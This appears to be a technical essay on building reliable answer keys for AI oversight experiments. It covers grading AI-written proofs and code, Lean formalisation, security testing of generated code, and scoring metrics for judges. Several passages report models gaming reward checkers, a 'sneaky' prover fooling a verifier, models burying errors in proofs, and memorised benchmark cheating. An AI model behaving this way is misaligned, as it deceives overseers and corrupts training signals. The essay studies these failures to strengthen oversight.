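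Four systems produced 39 solutions. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, and none made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar complaint about the first round in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which describes models burying a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Judges are likely to miss such flaws, so a critic that found them would be valuable, but it would get no credit for them if solutions were graded only on final answers.

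### Labeling steps and grading whole proofs

One alternative is to label every step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in some 75,000 model-written solutions. Step labels show where an argument first goes wrong, so an experimenter can check whether a critic objected to the right line.

Labeling each step takes about 11 labels per solution, and errors accumulate. If a labeler is wrong about 2% of steps, independently, an 11-step solution has a 20% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Step labels also miss some faults in the argument as a whole, since every line of a proof can be true even if the proof omits a case.

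Experts can instead grade the whole proof against a rubric, a written list of what earns credit. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training graded more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems. Two experts read each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof with complete logic but minor gaps in the explanation scored 0.9 out of 1, which counted as a pass. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof.

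Research-level proofs take longer to grade. First Proof brought together 30 referees for two days to grade its 39 solutions, which is up to a day and a half of expert time per solution.

Experts also make mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of their proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

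$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake. If two judges tend to overlook the same well-hidden mistakes, the true error rate is higher. Even specialists sometimes change their minds. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI first considered one of its First Proof attempts likely to be correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it.

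A rubric also has to separate correctness from presentation. First Proof's referees placed each solution in one of four categories, from "essentially flawless" to "should be rejected", and gave correctness the greatest weight. They also commented on exposition and citations, but a correct and comprehensible solution could not rank below "minor revisions", however badly written. Under the organizers' test, a mathematical gap was minor if the referee was confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it and saw no need to check the repair.

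In the third batch, in October, correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil, a system built by academics, solved nine. Another system received a zero for each of the five solutions it declined to submit, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof.

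Oversight experiments also need to separate the question of whether a proof is valid from the question of whether to accept it. A judge who rejects a valid but unreadable proof is wrong on the first question but may be right on the second.

### Grading proofs with AI

Language models grade proofs at a tiny fraction of the cost of human judges. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about $118 to have GPT-5 grade 292 proofs, or 40 cents each. Its verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. But most of the models they tested were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models, which is a reason not to use the model that wrote a proof to make its answer key.

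Results on other proofs are less encouraging. The table shows how often model graders passed proofs that experts had failed, and failed proofs that experts had passed.

| Model grader | Proofs | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 74.8% | about 2% |
| Three small models, unaided | Ramanujan Challenge | about 12% | 28.4% |
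| The same models, with a grading pipeline | Ramanujan Challenge | about 8% | 35.8% |

(The approximate figures follow from other numbers that the two studies published.)

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader in QEDBench overall, but experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. A stricter rubric barely changed its agreement with them. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%. Those rates are close only because DeepSeek-V3's many errors in each direction largely canceled out, so an overall pass rate is a poor check on a grader.

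The Ramanujan graders were much stricter, perhaps because only a complete proof counted as correct. Sorani and colleagues had received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code, so they built a pipeline to help grade them. Scripts first run the code and record what happens. A model then summarizes the written proof and the code separately and lists possible problems in each. It checks the two summaries for conflicts before a verdict is reached.

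The pipeline raised agreement with the experts on code from 54.2% to 63.3%, but agreement on written proofs fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. The graders passed nine fewer bad proofs out of 249 verdicts but failed 12 more good ones out of 162. This trades one kind of error for another and hardly improves the answer key.

Another problem is that the experts who gave the reference verdicts had AI assistance themselves. A single expert evaluated each part of a submission, with AI summaries available and help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus likewise received a model's list of possible issues. They said the list made them faster and more accurate, and the researchers found no sign that it had shifted their verdicts toward the model's. The researchers still withheld the lists in experiments where the same model selected the proofs.

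An oversight experiment needs at least that much caution. If the experts who write the answer key read comments from the same model that later serves as the critic, the critic may score well because its own comments influenced the key. Using a different model to help the experts reduces this risk, and having experts grade some proofs without AI help would show how large it is.

### What a formal proof checker certifies

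A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. In Lean, the most popular language for formal proofs among AI researchers, the author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a form a computer can read. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. It doesn't miss errors even in long proofs, and it takes very little compute to run.

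The kernel certifies only that the formal statement follows. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, stress that this does not establish that the statement expresses the intended problem. A simple example comes from Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, who asked people to formalize this problem: find all solutions of 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15), that is, all whole numbers *x* for which 12*x* leaves the same remainder as 9 on division by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5*n* + 2. One participant proved a statement equivalent to this:

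```lean
theorem one_way (x : ℤ) (h : 12 * x ≡ 9 [ZMOD 15]) :
    ∃ n : ℤ, x = 5 * n + 2
```

It states that every solution has the form 5*n* + 2. It leaves open whether every number of that form is a solution. The full claim needs "if and only if":

```lean
theorem both_ways (x : ℤ) :
    12 * x ≡ 9 [ZMOD 15] ↔ ∃ n : ℤ, x = 5 * n + 2
```

Suppose a model wrongly answers that every whole number is a solution. In the one-way form, its claim becomes "if *x* is a solution, then *x* is a whole number", which is true and trivial to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and the answer key would mark the wrong answer as correct.

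Seven people with some experience of Lean each attempted six problems in the study, three with AI tools and three without. Graders counted an attempt as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. AI tools raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). A few participants got the statement right but not the proof, or gave a valid proof of the wrong statement. Recordings of the 42 attempts total more than 80 hours, or about two hours each, even though the participants already had an ordinary proof to work from. The study dates from mid-2025, before coding agents were widely used, and formalization is now much faster.

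Faulty statements also turn up in contests and benchmarks. Of four Lean submissions evaluated for one of the Ramanujan Challenge's open conjectures, one was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two did not formalize the conjecture. Xin cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks in which automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible defects.

Lean also lets an author leave gaps on purpose. `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `axiom` adds an assumption without proof. Both are useful in unfinished work, and a file that contains them can still compile. Sorani and colleagues judged the code correct in none of the Ramanujan submissions with such gaps, compared with 58% of the other submissions that used Lean. A script can find these gaps, but a person has to decide whether the statement is right.

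Researchers now also use Lean for long research proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) mentions a 166-page proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came with a Lean formalization. Sorani and colleagues point out that a person checking a formal proof needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the problem statement, which saves a great deal of time.

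With formal checking, human judges therefore no longer need to follow the proof, but they have to decide whether the definitions and the statement match what the mathematician meant. An oversight experiment could study how well judges do this and whether a critic helps. It would need expert labels, because the kernel cannot check for that match.

Ordinary written proofs are also difficult to study because a formal proof can show that a theorem is true even when the accompanying written proof is invalid. Among the Ramanujan submissions with gap-free Lean files, only 49% of the written proofs were correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* treats the written proof and the formal proof as evidence on different questions, and an answer key should do the same. A proof checker can still settle some disputes about a written proof. For example, if a critic says that an intermediate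 claim is false, a formal proof of its negation shows that the critic is right.

A failed formal proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the idea may be sound but its translation into formal language faulty. An answer key that counts every failure as a wrong answer will therefore have many correct answers marked wrong.

### Building a key from several methods

An experimenter who uses Lean should write the formal statement before the author model starts and not let the model change it. A second expert should check the statement without seeing any proof. It also helps to try proving the statement with a deliberately wrong answer in it, such as "every whole number", much as mutation testing runs a test suite on faulty programs. If the proof succeeds, the statement is too weak.

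For written solutions with a final answer, answer matching can save most of the experts' time. In the example with 100 attempts, 72 have a wrong final answer. Once someone has checked that these are not false fails, we know those solutions are incorrect, and experts need to read only the 28 with the right answer. At 45 minutes each, this takes 21 hours instead of 75 for all 100.

The experts would find the eight unsound solutions among the 28, except any they misjudge. These solutions are worth reporting separately, because a judge who can work out the final answer but cannot follow the argument will accept all of them. An experimenter with only a few more hours of expert time could use them well by finding more solutions of this kind.

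## Scoring what tests leave out: security, readability and maintainability

A program can pass every test and still be unsafe to use. McAleese and colleagues give an example in their paper on CriticGPT, the critic they trained. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. A function with the fault their critic found might look like this:

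```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

An ordinary test suite might check that the function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. A more careful one might add `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, which `abspath` converts to `/etc/passwd`. The function passes all three tests, but it also opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, because that path also begins with `/safedir`.

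Suppose a judge accepts the function, then rejects it after reading the critic's comment about directories with similar names. A key based on the three tests scores the first decision as right and the second as wrong, so the experiment records the critic's correct objection as harm.

CriticGPT also flagged symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another location. Its suggested fix, comparing whole directory names with `os.path.commonpath`, keeps out `/safedir_private`, but a link inside `/safedir` can still lead elsewhere unless the program resolves links first. If an experimenter added only a test for the similar name, a function with this flaw could pass.

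In this example the task description forbids access to other files, so the answer key is only missing tests for a stated requirement. Most task descriptions don't mention security at all, and very few require code that the next developer can understand.

Security, readability and maintainability matter because the judge's verdict may be used as a reward when training the model that writes the code. If judges approve secure and insecure programs equally often, the reward does not favor the secure ones, which often take more work to write.

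### Hostile inputs, future changes and human readers

Functional tests mostly use inputs that an ordinary user might supply, so they can miss flaws that only an attacker's inputs would expose. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a function stores a user's value in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that a web server sends before a page. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote functions that stored the value without checking it, which lets an attacker add header lines by putting a line break in the value. All five sampled programs had this flaw and passed the functional tests.

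Some flaws don't affect the output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, had a coding agent rewrite the function that checks passwords in Django. The secure version takes about the same time in every case. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password to check. It gave the right answers, but an attacker could use the difference in speed to find out which usernames exist.

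Maintainability, meaning how easily developers can change the code later, is harder still to test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a C++ project to send all its warnings through one new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the program's current output can detect the difference. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

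Readability affects the oversight experiment itself, because a judge has to read the work. The early evidence comes from mathematics. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to solve grade-school problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became harder for people to check, and evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on them.

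To address this, the researchers set up a game between models. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it accepted. As training progressed, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. Writing that is easy to follow can therefore help or mislead a judge, depending on what the model that wrote it was rewarded for.

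An experimenter could measure readability without asking for opinions by giving judges programs whose correctness is already known and counting how many they misjudge in a fixed time. If two programs do the same thing, the one that judges get wrong more often is less readable in the sense that matters for oversight.

### How many working programs are insecure

The `/safedir` task comes from a 2022 study by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. *Do users write more insecure code with AI assistants?* compared how people handled security-related programming tasks with and without an early OpenAI model. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Newer benchmarks have no human participants and test a model's programs separately for function and security.

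*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing backends, the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, covering an average of 3.3 types of weakness, and the researchers ran these attacks on the finished programs. OpenAI's o1 produced the most working programs, at 60%. Around half of each model's working programs were vulnerable to at least one attack.

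Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark from tasks in large open-source projects. Each task requires an agent to add a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely and someone later fixed. The agents received a description of what the feature should do and a general reminder to consider security, but no specific security guidance. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, solving 57% of the 186 tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure.

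Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports a later run of SusVibes tasks by the security company Endor Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working solutions for 93.9% of the tasks, and 41.3% were also secure. The company's leaderboard shows 87.2% and 37.4% because it removes solutions that the model appeared to have memorized. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an answer key, since a memorized solution can still be correct.

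| Benchmark | What the model writes | Model | Share of working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, run by Al Mamun and Uddin | Single functions | Four open-weight models, 2026 | 29% |
| BaxBench | Backends of web applications | 11 models, early 2025 | About 50% |
| SusVibes | Features in large projects | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | 79% |
| SusVibes tasks, run by Endor Labs | Features in large projects | Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 56% |

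The rows use different models and tasks, so they don't show that larger programs are less secure, though that seems likely. SusVibes consists entirely of features that people got wrong, so its rates should be well above those for ordinary code. The best recent systems do much better on small tasks. On CWEval, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and a security-focused prompt wrote functions that were both working and secure in about 87% of cases, so at most about 13% of its working functions failed a security test.

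On the other hand, a program that withstands the attacks may be vulnerable to others. *MACGen* (2026) notes that CWEval tests only one way of triggering a vulnerability in each task. The shares in the table are therefore minimums where the security tests are fair.

The SusVibes figures show how badly an answer key based only on functional tests could mislead an experimenter. Claude 4 Sonnet produced about 106 working solutions, of which 22 were secure. Under that key, a judge who accepted all 106, including the 84 insecure ones, would score 100%, while a judge who accepted only the 22 secure ones would score 21%.

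### Scoring security together with function

Conversely, scoring security alone can reward code that doesn't work. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program can look secure because it returns a constant or leaves out the requested operation, which gives the attack nothing to act on.

This also happens in less obvious ways. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Qwen3-Coder-30B descriptions of relevant weaknesses for the header task, it wrote a function that blocked the attack but accepted only a single language code. The function rejected valid lists such as "en-US, en;q=0.9", which browsers routinely send. Four of the five programs sampled this way failed the functional tests.

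Security advice had a similar side effect in SusVibes. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were both working and secure, and 50.0% worked.

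Evaluations usually count a program as a success only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends this over averaging the two scores, because an average can hide a very poor result on one of them. It also recommends reporting the functional and security results separately, because very different failures can produce the same joint score.

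Better still, an oversight experiment can ask the judge separately whether the program works and whether it is secure, and score each answer against its own tests. A judge who rejects `open_safe` because of its security flaw then gets credit on the security question. A single verdict wouldn't show whether the judge had noticed the flaw or wrongly thought that the function couldn't open files.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

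The evaluation organization METR compared test results with human review of whole changes to software projects in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

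Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and one of the four still did not implement the core function correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code-quality problems. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of the tasks from scratch.

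The sample is too small to give a good estimate of the true rate. Even if half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, four out of four would fail review about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the maintainers who decide what goes into the projects' code, and they did not review any human changes for comparison. Both projects also have unusually high standards. A more useful finding is that problems with documentation, formatting and test coverage were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the tests seemed to provide almost no information about these qualities.

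METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on this design. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know which patches came from people.

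The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, down from 35 points, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

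The adjustment depends heavily on a sample of only 47 patches, so the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted score in the example would be 63% at the lower limit and 43% at the upper limit, instead of 50%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. The last two reasons are functional faults that the tests missed, so part of the disagreement between tests and maintainers comes from faulty patches that passed the tests. An experimenter studying maintainability should separate these rejections from those about quality.

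The review differed from normal practice in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and they might have recognized the accepted fixes, because the issues were old. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and more recent models may do better.

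For an oversight experiment, the rejected human patches may be the most important result. An answer key based on one maintainer's verdicts would label about a third of the human patches unacceptable, although the projects had accepted all of them. Dividing a model's average score by 68%, the share of human patches approved on review, corrects the average. But an answer key needs a reliable verdict on each patch, and the correction doesn't identify which ones the maintainer misjudged.

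### Building a second key

An experimenter can keep the functional tests and add a second answer key for the properties they miss. How to build that key depends on the property.

The best evidence that code is insecure is a successful attack, because anyone can repeat it. The main risk with security tests is that they reject secure programs for differing from the original fix. Zhao and colleagues checked their tests on three versions of each project. The version with the feature removed had to fail both the functional and the security tests. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. People then inspected every security test and rewrote those that depended on details of the fix.

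Compagna reports that, even after this check, some security tests required details that a programmer would be very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs left those tasks out of its scores. Judging by the percentages it published, they made up about a tenth of the 200 tasks it ran. It kept them to detect memorized fixes, which are the likely explanation when a model passes such a test.

The vulnerable and repaired versions would also be good material for testing judges. Both pass the functional tests but only one is secure, so a judge choosing between them has to evaluate security. The flaws are real mistakes by human developers, though a model's mistakes may differ. But the repairs are public, so a critic may recognize them. Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Fable 5.1, 16 of which were recall from training.

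Static analysis takes less work. An analyzer examines code without running it and reports patterns that are often dangerous, including on paths through the program that no test takes. But Vero and colleagues decided not to measure security with analyzers because they raise false alarms, miss entire classes of flaw and perform unevenly across languages. They did use one to help find ideas for attacks, which seems the right role for it in an answer key too. An expert can use the analyzer's reports to decide where to look, then confirm that the program is insecure with a working attack.

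Some aspects of maintainability can also be checked automatically. Lu and colleagues, who work at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, run a project's formatting checks and limit which files a change may modify. They also take the tests that the author model wrote and run them on the unrepaired code. These tests should fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair doesn't show that the repair did anything.

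The experimenter could also make a likely future change to each program and see what breaks. In the example with the warnings, the experimenter could redirect the new function's output to a file and check whether the whole message moved. This turns a reviewer's prediction into an ordinary test. The experimenter still has to choose which future changes are likely, and should do so before seeing the programs.

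Human reviewers need to score the rest. They should not know who or what wrote the program, what the judges decided or what the critic said. It helps to ask them separate questions about function, security and maintainability, just as First Proof's referees commented on exposition separately from correctness. Having them also score some human-written patches that projects have already accepted shows how strict they are.

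At least two people should review each program in a random sample. METR's maintainers each reviewed different patches, so its study can't show how often two of them would have agreed. Simple agreement can look impressive when most programs are acceptable, so Cohen's kappa is the better figure to report:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 programs and each marks 20 as hard to maintain, but only 12 programs are marked by both. They agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither marked, or 84% in all. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.5.

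A rubric can raise agreement by asking specific questions instead of a general one, such as whether the code is good. For Lu and colleagues' benchmark, FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They distinguished faults that would stop them from merging a change from faults they would merely prefer to see fixed. A program with any merge-blocking fault scores zero.

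The rubric writers then tested their criteria by writing a bad solution that might pass and a valid but unusual one that might fail, and revised the criteria if either was misjudged. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores differed accordingly. The company reports 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't report how often two maintainers applying the same rubric would agree. A language model grades solutions on the style and design criteria, so an oversight experiment would need to check its grades against people's and use a different model as the critic.

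### Does this bring back subjective judgment?

A skeptic could reasonably object that scoring code with maintainers and rubrics brings back the personal opinions that tests were meant to keep out of the answer key. If experts disagree about whether code is acceptable, the experiment may measure only whether the critic shares the taste of the experts who set the key.

The objection applies only weakly to attack tests. The experimenter does have to state what an attacker can do, such as whether they can create links inside `/safedir`, but the author of a functional test makes similar choices about which inputs matter. After that, the attack either works or it doesn't, and the result is the same for every judge.

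This objection is much stronger against reviews of maintainability, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows. Some of the disagreement among reviewers is probably random, and using more reviewers can reduce its effect. Shared preferences are a worse problem because adding reviewers doesn't remove them. If both the critic and the reviewers favor long comments and small functions, the critic will seem to improve the judges' decisions even if neither habit makes code easier to maintain.

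Leaving these properties out is still a judgment about how much they matter. A key made only of functional tests scores the 84 insecure solutions in SusVibes the same as the 22 secure ones, which gives security no weight. Most reviewers would not defend that choice, and it is easy to overlook because the results don't show it.

A reasonable compromise is to report the scores separately, without adding them together. Suppose a critic raises judges' accuracy by two points on function, 15 on security and eight on maintainability. A reader who distrusts the maintainers can ignore the last figure and keep the first two. The experimenter should choose the properties, the attacks and the rubric before collecting any verdicts, and publish the reviewers' agreement beside each score that depends on them. The experimenter should also drop any criterion on which the reviewers' agreement is little better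 than chance, because judges then have no stable verdict to match.

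## Scoring the judges, and how errors in the key distort the result

When the judging is over, the experimenter has two labels for every program, the judge's verdict and the answer key's. Suppose the key marks 75 of 100 programs correct, and a judge accepts 55 of those and five of the other 25:

| | Key: correct | Key: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 55 | 5 (false acceptances) |
| **Judge rejects** | 20 (false rejections) | 20 |

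Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key (75 of 100, or 75%). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts (5 of 25, or 20%). The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects (20 of 75, or 27%).

A judge who accepted all 100 programs without reading them would also be 75% accurate. So when most answers are right, assistance can raise accuracy just by making judges accept more answers.

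Macro-F1 penalizes this. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the programs the key marks correct and one for those it marks wrong. For each class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + e}$$

where $h$ is the number of programs in that class that the judge labeled correctly and $e$ is the judge's total number of mistakes. For someone who accepts everything, the F1 score is 150/175, or 0.86, on the correct programs and zero on the wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.43.

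The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four cells of the table. With TA and TR for true acceptances and rejections, and FA and FR for false ones, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TA \cdot TR - FA \cdot FR}{\sqrt{(TA+FA)(TA+FR)(TR+FA)(TR+FR)}}$$

The score equals 1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the key and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. If the judge accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

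| | Judge in the example | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 27% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| MCC | 0.47 | 0 |

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because the share of correct answers varied between their settings and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) prefer the MCC, partly because it can detect when a judge becomes too lenient or too strict.

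Both measures still depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers. For example, if half the programs are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, a macro-F1 of 0.80 and an MCC of 0.61. If 90% are correct, the same judge has an accuracy of 88%, a macro-F1 of 0.73 and an MCC of 0.49. It is therefore safer to compare studies by the two error rates, or by the difference between the two acceptance rates (Youden's index), which is 0.6 for this judge in both cases.

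### When verdicts become rewards

In training, Youden's index measures how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one. If an accepted answer earns one point, a correct answer earns an average of 0.9 points from this judge and a wrong one earns 0.3, a difference of 0.6. In a simplified model of training, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the author model improves if the index is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

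Two judges with the same index can have different effects. In *Checking the Checkers*, code-writing models trained on rewards with an index of 0.3 reached a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Models trained on error-free rewards scored 20.8.

The damage can be much greater if the author model learns what triggers a false acceptance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added faults to the program that checked the answers. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and kept improving. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to *Checking the Checkers*,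 accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Accuracy could collapse this way even when the checker rarely made the mistake at the start of training.

Random errors do much less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model to write short programs and sometimes inverted every reward for a problem. When each problem had a 20% chance of inversion, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result, although the uncertainty was larger than one point. Inverting rewards with probability $e$ multiplies the average training signal by $1-2e$, so the signal keeps the correct sign as long as $e$ is below one half.

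A judge's false acceptance rate on a fixed set of programs is only a rough guide to how often the judge would accept wrong programs in training. Reading the wrong programs it accepted helps, because they may share a feature that an author model could learn to add, such as a comment asserting that the code handles every case.

### How errors in the key shrink the measured uplift

So far the key has been treated as correct, but real keys contain false passes and false fails. Let $p$ be the share of programs that are truly correct, and let $s$ and $f$ be the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs. The judge's true accuracy is

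$$ps + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Let $a$ be the key's false-pass rate and $b$ its false-fail rate. We assume for now that the key's errors are independent of the verdicts once we know whether a program is correct. So, for example, the judge is as likely to accept a wrong program that passes the tests as one that fails them.

The experiment scores a verdict as right whenever it matches the key. For a correct program, this happens if the judge accepts it and the key passes it, or if the judge rejects it and the key fails it. The probability is

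$$s(1-b) + (1-s)b = b + (1-2b)s$$

For an incorrect program, the verdict matches if both reject it or both accept it:

$$(1-f)(1-a) + fa = (1-a) - (1-2a)f$$

Measured accuracy is $p$ times the first expression plus $1-p$ times the second. Assistance changes $s$ and $f$ but nothing else, so the remaining terms cancel when we subtract the unassisted score from the assisted one:

$$\text{measured uplift} = p(1-2b)\,\Delta s - (1-p)(1-2a)\,\Delta f$$

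Here $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ are the changes in the two acceptance rates. With a perfect key, $a$ and $b$ are zero and the formula gives the true uplift.

Suppose half of 1,000 programs are correct, and a test suite passes all the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate for wrong programs from 40% to 20% without changing the rate for correct programs. The judge makes 100 fewer mistakes, a true uplift of 10 percentage points, but the measured uplift is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 points.

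A false-pass rate of 10% is realistic. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public code tests caught 82–91% of truly wrong programs and passed the other 9–18%. At those rates, the contribution from wrong programs shrinks to 64–82% of its true size. This error is tolerable if the question is whether a critic helps at all and the critic doesn't make the judge worse on either correct or wrong programs. The measured effect then has the right sign as long as both of the key's error rates are below 50%.

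A critic that makes the judge stricter about everything is a harder case, because the gain on wrong programs and the loss on correct ones shrink by different amounts. Suppose that, with the same programs and tests, the judge's acceptance rate falls by 20 points for wrong programs and 18 points for correct ones. The true uplift is plus one point, but the measured uplift is minus one.

### When assistance finds what the tests miss

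Judges' errors are often not independent of errors in the key. A bug that no test triggers is likely to be subtle, so an unassisted judge will often miss it too. A good critic may be most useful on programs with such bugs.

In the example, 50 of the 500 wrong programs pass the tests. Suppose the judge accepts 20 of these 50 when unassisted but rejects all 50 with a critic's help, and no other verdicts change. The judge then makes 20 fewer mistakes, a true uplift of two points. But the key marks those 20 programs as correct, so the experiment records 20 new mistakes and a measured uplift of minus two points.

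A simple identity covers both cases and needs no assumption about independence. On every program that the key labels wrongly, an improvement by the judge counts as a mistake and a mistake counts as an improvement. Therefore

$$\text{measured uplift} = \text{true uplift} - 2 \times \text{the part of it that comes from mislabeled programs}$$

| What assistance changes | True uplift | Part from mislabeled programs | Measured uplift |
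|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts half as many wrong programs of every kind | +10 | +1 | +8 |
| The judge accepts half as many of the 450 wrong programs that fail the tests | +9 | 0 | +9 |
| The judge rejects all 50 wrong programs that pass the tests, after accepting 20 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| The judge accepts all 50 wrong programs that pass the tests, after accepting 20 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

The key has the same 10% false-pass rate in every row. Publishing that rate is useful, but readers can't work out from it alone how much to correct the measured uplift, or even in which direction.

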